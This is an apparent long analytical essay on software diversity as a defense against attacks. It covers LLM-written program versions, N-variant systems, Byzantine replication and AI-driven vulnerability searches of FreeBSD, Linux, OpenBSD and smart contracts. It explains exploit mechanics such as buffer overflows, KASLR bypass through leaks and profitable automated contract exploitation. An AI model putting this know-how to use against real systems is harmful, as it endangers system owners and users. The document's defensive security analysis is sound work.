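Language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, so researchers have repeated these experiments with programs written by models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million more. These programs were better than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared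 with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Of the 210 possible pairs of failing programs, 121 (58%) failed on exactly the same inputs. These pairs included programs written in different languages and by different companies' models.

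Ron and colleagues still found a benefit from voting. They formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One program accounted for 10,469 failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting did little to correct the most common mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

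Almeida and colleagues published a larger study in July 2026. They used three programming-contest problems, with thousands of human solutions from before language models were common. For each problem, 14 models wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Almeida and colleagues paired programs from the same source and from different sources, and counted a failure only when both programs failed the same test. To compare pairs at equal reliability, they removed the worst programs from each pool until its average failure rate fell to a chosen level.

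They reported how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. The inverse of that number is the chance that the second program fails on a test the first has failed, which makes it a kind of carry-over for accidental failures. These are the results for one problem, called 3n+1, when a single program fails one test in 10,000:

| Pair | Chance that the second program fails too |
|---|---|
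| Two human-written programs | 1 in 168 |
| Two programs from a pool of both kinds | 1 in 561 |
| Two model-written programs | 1 in 3,345 |
| One human-written and one model-written | 1 in 6,342 |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 1 in 10,000 |

On one problem, the model-written programs overlapped less in their failures than the human-written ones, and pairing a human with a model worked best. The other two problems gave smaller or mixed gains. On the second, among programs with a failure rate of one in 100,000, when one program in a pair failed, the other also failed in one case in 407 for human–model pairs, 212 for human pairs and 119 for model pairs. If the programs failed independently, it would be only one case in 100,000. On the third problem, human pairs did better than model pairs at that failure rate. Many of the models' programs had failed nearly every test there, possibly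 because they got the output format wrong.

Almeida and colleagues think mixed pairs do well because humans and models find different tests hard. In the 3n+1 problem, for example, a program receives two numbers and must examine every number between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the tests, so the human programmers probably forgot that the range could be given backwards. The models' training data may have covered this mistake, since contest problems have long been discussed online. But the mistake cannot explain the figures in the table, because a program that makes it fails about three-quarters of the tests and would be filtered out long before the average failure rate reached one in 10,000.

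Those figures are fragile because they come from the few imperfect programs that remain after filtering. For 3n+1, when a single program failed one test in 20,000, pairing a model's C++ program with a model's Java program reduced failures by a factor of 44,378, compared with the factor of 20,000 expected if the two failed independently. The difference in language may have helped, but Almeida and colleagues warn that one remaining type of mistake can inflate results at such low failure rates. Changing the language did much less in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where the same misunderstanding of geometry appeared in all three languages. Raising the temperature made the models' programs less alike in how they failed on two of the problems, but it also reduced the number of valid programs and made no difference to pairs that included a human-written program.

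None of these experiments involved an attacker. They counted wrong answers to ordinary inputs, whereas an exploit usually relies on an input that ordinary use would never produce, such as the overlong sender's name in the mail-program example. Two programs could give different wrong answers to ordinary inputs and still both lack the length check, or give the same wrong answers when only one of them lacks it. The experiments are good evidence that programmers working separately make the same mistakes, but they do not provide a value of q for vulnerabilities. Records of real flaws in competing products are more direct evidence of that value.

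### Variants that receive the same input

In the examples so far, an attacker who breaks one version gets the machines that run it. A defender can instead run several versions as a single system, so that the attacker has to defeat more than one at once. Knight and Leveson described early examples built for safety. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when the outputs of two programs differed.

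In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) applied the same idea to attacks, using artificial diversity. Their system copies every input to all the variants, and a monitor compares their behavior. In one design, a server runs as two variants that contain the same flaw. Every memory address begins with the bit 0 in the first variant and 1 in the second, so if an exploit supplies a complete memory address, that address is invalid in one of them. That variant crashes, and the monitor stops the system before the compromised variant can send anything out.

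Unlike address randomization, this protection needs no secret, so it works even if the attacker knows the source code, both memory layouts and how the monitor works. No amount of offline search will find a working exploit of this kind, because no single input can contain an address that is valid in both variants. The protection also works when the variants share their flaws, because Cox and colleagues construct them so that no attack of a certain type can succeed against both. Separately written programs, by contrast, may or may not fail on different inputs.

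The guarantee covers only that type of attack. An exploit that overwrites neighboring data without supplying a full address may work in both variants at once, and an attack on a missing password check would too. An attacker might also use small timing differences to bring the variants into different states, then compromise one while the other behaves normally. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues later extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data. The system has to run every computation more than once, and an attacker who cannot break in can still interrupt the service by triggering the alarm.

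The strongest test results come from Galois, a company that worked on this kind of defense for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its paper *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity* reports that a separate team tried to attack the Apache web server and other programs through flaws modeled on common real ones. The attackers had the source code and every variant's binary, and in later rounds the full contents of the variants' memory. In effect, they were given the flaws and anything a memory leak could reveal. Galois reports that the defense still held. This is the developer's own account, and it does not give the number of attempts or the time the attackers had.

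### Randomizations that cancel each other

If an attack has probability P of succeeding against one variant, using N variants does not necessarily reduce that probability to Pᴺ. Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* explains why this is true even for randomizations that work well separately.

Suppose the mail program now runs as two variants that receive the same input. The attacker's overlong name overwrites the address the program will jump to next. The code the attacker wants to run is at address 500 in the first variant and 900 in the second. If the memory around the buffer is arranged the same way in both, the name writes the same bytes over both jump addresses. Those bytes can match the code's address in only one variant, so the other crashes and reveals the attack.

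If the defender also shuffles the items stored around the buffer, the jump address might be 16 bytes past the start of the buffer in the first variant and 24 bytes in the second. The attacker can then write 500 at position 16 and 900 at position 24. Each variant reads the address that works for it, so a single input compromises both, and the added randomization cancels the protection the first one gave.

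Other additions can also make attacks harder to detect. Random padding between stored items can absorb an overflow, so an attack that succeeds in one variant is less likely to cause revealing damage in another. A compiler feature called SafeStack moves vulnerable buffers away from the jump addresses. This normally improves security, but it also lets an overflow reach another function's data without crossing a jump address, which would have exposed the attack. Galois therefore recommends including two variants with the same arrangement of data but different arrangements of code. A third variant with the data in reverse order can catch overflows that run in only one direction.

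### Replicas that outvote a compromised machine

Some services can stop at the first disagreement, but others must keep running. Byzantine fault-tolerant replication lets a service continue while an attacker controls some of its machines. Several computers, called replicas, handle the same requests and exchange messages to agree on the results. The system needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f that may behave in any way.

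If up to f of a system's n replicas may be compromised, those f may never reply, so the system must be able to decide after n − f replies. But the missing replicas may be correct and merely slow, in which case up to f of the replies received may be false. Correct replies are certain to outnumber false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1, which means four replicas are needed to tolerate the compromise of one.

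Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, point out that this guarantee depends on the replicas failing independently. If all four run the same program, one exploit may work on every one. Suppose, in the defender's favor, that the replicas share no flaws and that the attacker compromises each with an independent probability p in a given period, such as a month. A system of four falls if the attacker compromises at least two. The probability is

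1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³ = 6p² − 8p³ + 3p⁴

The table compares this with a larger replicated system and with four variants that an attacker must compromise all at once.

| One machine (p) | 4 replicas, surviving 1 | 7 replicas, surviving 2 | 4 variants that must all fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

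When p is small, replication helps a great deal. When p exceeds (5 − √13)/6, or about 0.23, a four-replica system is more likely to be compromised than a single machine, because the attacker has four targets and needs only two. With seven replicas, this threshold is about 0.26. Adding more replicas moves it toward one third but never past it, because a large system is almost always compromised if the attacker can expect to compromise more than a third of its replicas.

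Beyond the crossover, diversity among the replicas makes the system less safe. Four identical replicas that share an exploitable flaw fall together with probability p. At p = 0.5, they are safer than a system of four different replicas, which falls with probability 0.69. A system of n variants that falls only if all of them fall has no crossover, because pⁿ is never greater than p.

When exploits are easier to find, p rises. If it goes from 0.1 to 0.3, a single replica is three times as likely to be compromised, but the risk to the system of four rises almost sevenfold, from 0.052 to 0.35. Defenders can lower p by restarting the replicas from clean copies more often. If restarting twice as often cuts p to 0.05 for each half of the period, the system's risk over the whole period falls from 0.052 to about 0.028. But an attacker with a working exploit could reuse it after a restart, so Vogel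 and colleagues suggest replacing the replicas with newly diversified ones each time.

Shared flaws do the most damage where replication otherwise works best. Suppose each of four replicas has a 0.01 probability of falling, and a tenth of that comes from a flaw they all share. The shared flaw alone has a 0.001 probability of bringing down the system, while the entire risk with independent replicas would be 0.0006. The total risk with the shared flaw is about 0.0015.

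### Replicas rewritten by language models

Few operators can afford four separately written versions of the complicated software that runs a replicated service. Vogel and colleagues built PatchyBFT to make versions automatically. It uses several language models to rewrite an existing program one function at a time, then combines the rewritten functions differently for each replica. It keeps a rewrite only if the program still compiles and passes its tests, the source is not a close copy of the original, and the compiled code differs. Vogel and colleagues tried it on three replication programs written in Rust and replaced up to 65% of a program's lines.

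This method can remove a flaw, which a diversifying compiler cannot do. Vogel and colleagues tested this on three known bugs: an unpublished one in the replication program Themis, which let one replica impersonate another, and two publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Rust code. They gave the models the faulty functions without mentioning these bugs, but told them to check whether each function was correct and fix any bug they found. The rewrites removed all three bugs, though three cases are too few to show how often to expect such repairs.

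A fourth bug, also in Themis, survived. A model detected that the function used a wrong number, but correcting it would have meant changing the function's inputs, which the instructions did not allow. Since PatchyBFT rewrites one function at a time, it is unlikely to repair flaws in how functions work together, and every replica may keep them. Vogel and colleagues also asked the models for new code from a description alone, but the results did not fit into the existing program.

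The rewriting also introduced new bugs. When Vogel and colleagues ran four fully rewritten replicas together, they had to remove seven rewrites that had passed the earlier checks. Four of these caused trouble only in combination with other rewrites. The system then ran without a failure through 100 simulated runs in which the leading replica crashed and a 24-hour test with 3.3 billion requests, but none of these tests included an attack.

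Vogel and colleagues estimated the effect on security with a model in which each replica has 200 functions where a bug could let an attacker take over. They set the chance that an attacker exploits any given bug at either 1.3% or 3.7%, figures taken from earlier studies. They conclude that even at 3.7%, the system stays protected when rewriting adds bugs to up to 10% of the functions, as long as the bugs are at least 90% independent between replicas.

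The crossover calculation gives a less favorable result. If 10% of 200 functions contain bugs, each replica has 20. If each bug gives the attacker a separate 3.7% chance, the probability of compromising a replica is 1 − 0.963²⁰, or about 0.53, and a system of four independent replicas is compromised with probability 0.73. At 1.3% per bug, the probability for one replica is 0.23, almost exactly at the crossover. The more optimistic conclusion seems to count mainly the bugs that replicas share. If 2 of the 20 are shared, the attacker has only about a 7% chance of exploiting at least one of them. But an attacker can also use a different bug against each replica, which becomes more practical as exploits get cheaper to find.

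The exploit rates may be out of date too. In the ExploitGym tests, Mythos Preview exploited 5% of the flaws it was given even with mitigations on, although it did not have to find them first and the programs were different.

Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show how independent the bugs are. Their checks establish that the source and compiled code differ between versions, which is a much weaker property. Ron and colleagues collected programs in Pascal, Python and Rust that differed at least as much, yet many failed on exactly the same inputs.

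## Reports of AI searches across many different programs

When two versions share no flaws, the protection from design diversity depends on the discovery cost D. Since late 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators have published accounts of campaigns in which AI models searched many unrelated programs for vulnerabilities. An operating system and a video decoder share practically no code, so these campaigns give an idea of an attacker's discovery cost for one more program when nothing carries over from the last one.

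### One procedure for every program

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They used the same procedure on operating systems, browsers, media software and cryptography libraries. They put each program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. Mythos Preview then rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that interprets data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model were each given one file, starting with the highest-rated, and a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". Each copy read the code, guessed at flaws and ran the program to test its guesses. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

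Applying this procedure to a new program requires changing little except the contents of the container. A human expert on one operating system's network code would need a long time to become an expert on video formats, which used to make design diversity a better defense. If a program's source code is closed, the model first reconstructs plausible source code from the binary, then searches it in the same way.

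Carlini and colleagues also ran a broader test on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched targets. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, took full control of none.

### The price of a flaw in one more program

Carlini and colleagues give prices for two of the four searches in this table:

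| Program | Size of the search | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | a remote crash and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | several hundred runs | about $10,000 | several vulnerabilities |
| FreeBSD | hundreds of files, several hours | not given | a remote takeover |
| Linux kernel | several thousand scans | not given | local takeovers, no remote one |

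The main finding in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was a 27-year-old flaw that lets anyone who can connect to a machine crash it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could know in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed, so an attacker would have to pay for the failures too. If the flaw was equally likely to turn up in any run, an attacker who paid about $20 a run and stopped on finding it would spend about $10,000 on average. The full $20,000 for all thousand runs, though, also bought several dozen other findings.

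Neither price includes building an exploit, which is also part of D. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes the machine. The FFmpeg flaw that the report describes in detail lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. They give two examples of building exploits from known Linux flaws, one costing under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. They had asked Mythos Preview to pick promising flaws from a list of 100, and it picked 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. These figures suggest that D is somewhat more than $20,000 for a well-examined program with an exploitable flaw, although the report doesn't give the costs of both finding a flaw and building an exploit for any single program.

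An attacker also needs the second program to have a flaw worth finding, and most programs probably do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its effort to find and repair flaws with the model Mythos Preview, describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 62%. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or almost four per project, though some projects may have many and others none. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, and Mythos Preview built an exploit for that flaw that could forge a bank website's certificate. A manufacturer could have chosen wolfSSL to avoid OpenSSL, a better-known library for the same job, but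 AI searches have found flaws in both.

If attacking each program costs $20,000, the earlier break-even formula implies that a defender with a million machines worth $10 each would need more than 500 separately written programs, each on an equal share of the machines, to make attacking another one unprofitable, and no market offers 500 operating systems. At the 10 to 18 cents per machine that Herley cited, between five and nine programs would be enough. Design diversity can therefore still deter an attacker who wants large numbers of ordinary computers, but not one who targets valuable machines.

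### FreeBSD and Linux

The FreeBSD flaw is much like the mistake in the mail-program example. A file-sharing service in the kernel copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a buffer with room for 96. The compiler added no stack canary, because the setting FreeBSD used protects only functions that contain arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same address every time, so machines running the same build had the same gadgets at the same addresses, and the exploit did not need a leak to find them.

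The attack did need one value that differed between machines. The service ignored messages without a valid handle, which the attacker could work out only from the machine's identity number and start time. Trying all 4.3 billion possibilities might have taken months. Mythos Preview found that if the machine runs a newer version of the same service, that version gives the identity number and approximate start time to anyone who asks, so the attacker needed only one request and a few guesses. The full attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six. The attack gave anyone who could reach the service complete control of the machine.

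Linux resisted remote attacks better. Mythos Preview found kernel flaws that corrupt memory, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit. The model did build nearly a dozen local exploits, which give full control of a machine to an attacker who can already run an ordinary program on it. Each combined two, three or four flaws. Typically, one flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, which defeated KASLR, and another let the attacker change the data that determined their privileges.

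Address randomization (KASLR) may not fully explain the difference between FreeBSD and Linux. The FreeBSD buffer also lacked a canary, and Linux has many other protections. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's protections collectively and did not test Linux with KASLR turned off.

The failures on Linux are also consistent with a fairly low price for a remote exploit. If 3,000 independent scans each had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing one, there would still be about a 5% chance that all of them failed. At OpenBSD's price of $20 a scan, an exploit would then cost $20,000 on average. The failures are good evidence that a remote Linux exploit cost more than $20,000 in April 2026, but they don't show whether it cost $50,000 or whether the model couldn't produce one at all.

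### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues concluded that mitigations which mainly make an attack tedious "may become considerably weaker", because models get through tedious work quickly. They expected hard barriers such as KASLR and W^X to remain important. W^X lets a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both.

KASLR is a surprising example, since their own local exploits got past it. In one of the exploits for known flaws, the model could read kernel memory one byte at a time. Linux keeps a table of function addresses at a fixed location even when KASLR is on, so the model could get one function's address in eight reads and use it to locate the rest of the kernel's code. In another case, the kernel made one of its addresses available to ordinary programs by design, so the attacker could get past KASLR without a memory error.

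One way to tell a hard barrier from a weaker defense is to ask whether an attacker can get through by doing more offline search. KASLR is a hard barrier, apart from lucky guesses, if the attacker cannot make the target leak its layout. If a leak exists, KASLR only adds to the one-time work of discovery, so its strength depends on how rare leaks are. Leaks seem to be plentiful for local attackers, whose programs can make many kinds of requests to the kernel. Remote attackers have fewer ways to get a reply, which may be why KASLR holds up better against them.

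Design diversity counts as friction under this test because the second program contains no secret, so the attacker only has to run another search. It is a hard barrier only if the second program has no exploitable flaw.

Artificial diversity is also friction when the attacker can obtain the target's variant. Carlini and colleagues note that recompiling the kernel with different settings would probably break their Linux exploits "for boring reasons", but an attacker with a copy of the new build could adjust them offline. A build the attacker cannot obtain is the same kind of barrier as KASLR, except that the attacker has to leak more secrets. Snow and colleagues showed with their script that repeated leaks can defeat this barrier too.

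Unique builds might also become more useful against exploits developed from security updates. Franz argued that they would stop attackers from comparing a program before and after an update. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working from public patches, produced its first exploit for a Windows kernel flaw within 31 minutes. Unique builds would do little to prevent such exploits in open-source software, because the corrected source code is public.

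Moving-target defenses are hard barriers only while the system changes faster than an attacker can leak and use the secret. The N-variant system of Cox and colleagues comes closer to a hard barrier because it has no secret to leak, but it protects only against attacks that supply a full address. Some of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues report, such as several ways to log in without a password, do not depend on addresses.

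### Smart contracts as a population of different programs

A better test of design diversity would be to search thousands of different programs for exploits and compare the cost with what an attacker could steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. An attacker can copy the blockchain and practice on the target's exact code and current state, so the live cost m is close to zero. Researchers can estimate an attack's value from the money it takes in simulation.

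The benchmark SCONE-bench contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together exploited 207 of them, taking $550 million in simulated funds. This does not show whether such attacks would be profitable, because every contract in the benchmark was already known to have a flaw, and a real attacker would also pay to search contracts that have none.

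To include that cost, Xiao and colleagues looked for new flaws in recently deployed contracts. Out of 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months, they chose 2,849 that issued a standard kind of token, had published source code, had traded in September 2025 and had at least $1,000 available for trading. In October 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
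| Cost of the whole scan | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Exploitable contracts found | 2 |
| Cost per exploitable contract | $1,738 |
| Average revenue from each | $1,847 |
| Average profit from each | $109 |

In the first contract, a function meant only to calculate a user's reward also paid it, so the agent called the function repeatedly and sold the extra tokens for about $2,500. The second contract did not check who was entitled to withdraw certain fees. A real attacker found the same flaw four days later and took about $1,000.

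Differences in code protected these contracts, mainly by limiting how much an attacker could gain from each flaw. If all 2,849 had run the same program, either flaw might have exposed all of them, but because their code differed, the agent could steal from only two. The differences didn't make searching all of them expensive, though. On average, checking a contract cost $1.22 and brought in $1.30.

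We can't conclude much from so small a profit about whether such attacks are profitable in general. Without the first flaw, the attacker would have lost about $2,300. If the attacker had found that flaw in June, when the token had the most money available for trading, the flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000. The cost also leaves out the labor of building the system. But Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens (units of text) a model needs for a successful exploit had fallen by about two-thirds over four generations of Anthropic's models. If the scan's cost fell by as much, the profit would rise from about $200 to about $2,500.

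The contracts were also more alike than they looked, because developers copy code. On one contract in the benchmark, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also attacking other tokens with the same faulty pattern and every pool of money that traded the vulnerable token. Copied code raises q between supposedly separate programs, so an attacker doesn't need a new search for each one.

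In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an update using 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The researchers calculated that the amount Anthropic's newest models could steal had been doubling every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.1 months for the earlier ones.

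These revenue figures are weaker evidence about diversity than the 2025 scan. All 12 contracts were known to have been exploited, each model had eight attempts at each, and the update does not report a cost per contract. A few large thefts also dominate the totals. In the original study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money taken from recent targets. A model that exploits one more rich contract can double its total without being much better at attacking contracts in general.

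### Doubts about the search reports

Anthropic sells the model whose abilities these reports describe, and in April it withheld most of the evidence. Carlini and colleagues said that publishing the details would have been irresponsible because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. For some of the flaws and exploits, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it matches the hash from April, but until then the hash proves nothing about what the document contains.

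In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. In June, after Anthropic's update, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) still described something about the data as "fishy" and objected to the missing details.

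The essay mentions 181 usable attacks on Firefox, compared with two by the previous model. According to a footnote in the report by Carlini and colleagues, the test imitated part of Firefox without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. The 181 successes therefore show skill at one stage of an attack, and each would need at least one more exploit to take over a user's computer.

Schneier and Lie write that language models work best on material similar to their training data, such as popular open-source software, so they may be worse at finding flaws in industrial controllers, medical devices or a regional bank's systems. If so, D is higher for unusual programs than the prices for OpenBSD and FFmpeg suggest. But they warn that an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Unusual software has also often had less scrutiny, so it may contain flaws that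 are easier to find.

A different objection is that Mythos Preview was not needed for these results. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, gave small, cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function and some explanation of what it does. He reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models found the overflow. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Fort skipped most of the search by telling the models where to look and giving them hints. Fort acknowledged that his test did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. When he gave six of the models the repaired function, three still reported a vulnerability every time, and only one was right in all three runs.

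Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gave every file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 in all, to one of OpenAI's smallest models without hints. It also scanned the OpenBSD kernel. The model charges for both scans and the related tests came to less than $100, which excludes Fort's time and the coding assistants that helped him review the results. The FreeBSD scan produced hundreds of reports, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that the system was most confident about. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD developer confirmed at least one, but Fort did not show a working exploit for any of them.

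AISLE sells a competing product, so Fort has a reason to play down Mythos Preview. If he is right, though, the cost argument for diversity is weaker, because an attacker could use a cheap public model to search one more program for even less than Carlini and colleagues reported.

### What later disclosures have confirmed

Some of the claims from April now have support from outside Anthropic. FreeBSD published an advisory for the file-sharing flaw in March, and AISLE lists two more FreeBSD advisories that credit Nicholas Carlini "using Claude". According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview. By May, outside firms had judged about 91% of the high-severity findings they reviewed to be real flaws, though some were less serious than the model had rated them.

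Independent counts are more mixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that in September only 10.5% of the 26,153 claimed findings appeared in Anthropic's public ledger. By November the share had risen to 19.4% of 37,966, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and VulnCheck questions how Anthropic accounted for these in its claimed accuracy of 94%. VulnCheck could also attribute 442 entries in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. These entries show that the searches find many real flaws, but they cover only a small part of the findings Anthropic claims.

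Accuracy also depends on who checks the reports first. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program. VulnCheck says the scanner that produced them leaves more of the checking to developers. An attacker can rule out false reports by testing exploits on a private copy of the program.

Searching a program once does not find all its flaws. AISLE says it found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its scan. Separate searches also find some of the same flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases of a researcher independently discovering a bug that AI tools had already found. An attacker searching a program that defenders have already scanned may therefore find either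 a new flaw or one the defenders know about but have not yet fixed.

There is much less evidence that attackers use these flaws. VulnCheck knew of real attacks using only two of the 442. Anthropic reports flaws privately before publishing them, which gives developers time to fix them before attackers learn of them, so the low number is weak evidence of what attackers could do with their own searches.

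## Vulnerability and attack records from deployed systems

Public databases of known flaws and the products that contain them allow a rough estimate of q, the chance that a flaw in one program also exists in another, but the estimate is probably too low.

### Flaws that rival products share

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), studied whether running the replicas of a fault-tolerant service on different operating systems could prevent the same attack from compromising them all. Using about 15 years of entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, they counted the flaws listed for more than one of 11 operating systems and found that several combinations shared few. The results suggest that the approach can work if the operator chooses the systems carefully.

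Han, Gao and Deng asked a similar question about applications in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2009). Using vulnerabilities published in 2007, they compared rival products that do the same job and single products that run on several operating systems. Most either lacked the same vulnerability or could not be compromised with the same exploit. The distinction between these two cases matters when AI makes exploits easy to adapt, because the attacker incurs D again only if the vulnerability is missing.

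Both studies may understate how many flaws products share, because a database lists a flaw under a product only if someone has found it there. Suppose two products share a flaw, researchers have a 20% chance of finding it in each, and nobody who finds it in one checks the other. The database would then list the flaw in 36% of cases, but under both products in only 4%, so eight in nine such flaws on record would wrongly appear to affect only one product. If AI search raised the chance of finding the flaw in each product to 80%, that share would fall to one in three. The recorded overlap would rise steeply even if the products stayed the same.

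Other overlaps are missing from the database for different reasons. If two teams make the same mistake in separate code, the database may have two unrelated entries for it. Some flaws have no entry. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which covers research by Google Threat Intelligence Group, notes that cloud providers often repair flaws found by AI without requesting an entry.

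Different products can also share a flaw because they share a component. Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave come from four companies, but all use the V8 engine, so switching between them does not protect against a flaw in V8. Many desktop programs, such as Discord, also contain a copy of V8, but looking up a V8 flaw under Chrome will not produce a list of them.

Mansourzadeh treats each computer as a combination of components. In her example, an exploit requires Windows, an Intel processor and one particular application, so replacing any of the three should stop it. When an exploit requires only a component that several products share, counting the products overstates their diversity.

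### Ethereum's independent clients

The blockchain Ethereum uses design diversity as a matter of policy. Each computer on the network (a node) runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which helps the nodes agree on a single history. Separate teams write competing clients of both kinds in languages including Go, Rust and Java. The Ethereum website's page *Client diversity* (2025) gives their shares as of October 2025, and Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* gives a count from June 2026:

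| Client | Kind | *Client diversity*, October 2025 | Ethernodes, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | execution | 41% | 39.5% |
| Nethermind | execution | 38% | 27.2% |
| Besu | execution | 16% | 11.5% |
| Erigon | execution | 3% | 4.7% |
| Reth | execution | 2% | 14.6% |
| Lighthouse | consensus | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Prysm | consensus | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Teku | consensus | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Nimbus | consensus | 8.7% | 6.3% |
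| Lodestar | consensus | 2.7% | 4.2% |

The two columns may not be comparable, because Ethernodes counts every node equally, regardless of how much money its owner has at stake. By Neti and colleagues' order-2 diversity number, the five execution clients of October 2025 provided about as much diversity as three equally popular clients would, and so did the consensus clients.

Ethereum validators put up deposits and vote on blocks of transactions. The shares matter because a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all deposits have voted for it. If a bug disables validators with more than a third of the deposits, the network stops finalizing blocks. A bug that affects validators with more than two-thirds of them could make the network finalize an invalid block.

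In January 2024, a bug in the Ethereum client Nethermind took about 8% of validators offline, and developers fixed it within four hours, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. At the time, 84% of validators used another client, Geth, and users pointed out that the same failure in Geth would have stopped finalization.

Validators running the majority client could also lose 90% of their deposits in about 40 days if it failed, compared with 0.4% if a minority client failed, according to an estimate reported by FXStreet (2024). The 90% follows from Ethereum's rules. When the network can't finalize blocks, it drains the deposits of offline validators until the online validators hold two-thirds of what remains. If 84% of deposits are offline and 16% online, the offline deposits must shrink from 84% to 8% of the original total, a loss of about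 90%.

This penalty gives validators a reason to avoid the most popular client. The penalty and a public campaign provided the coordination that Neti and colleagues thought would help. Coinbase, one of the largest validators, announced that it would move to several clients. Geth's share has since fallen by about half, if the counts from 2024 and 2025 are comparable.

The clients still have flaws. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK found weaknesses in Besu that could have made nodes unstable, and that Besu's developers released fixes on July 27, 2026. If Besu's share of deposits was close to its share of nodes, the network could have kept finalizing blocks even if every Besu node had crashed.

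Lighthouse, however, has a share above one third in both counts, so an attacker who could crash it might stop finalization with a single flaw. In October 2025, an attacker would probably have needed flaws in both Geth and Nethermind to make the network finalize an invalid block. Having to find one more flaw at the prices Carlini and colleagues reported would hardly deter anyone from attacking a network that holds so much money, so the policy mainly limits the damage from one flaw.

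### AI searches of Ethereum's code

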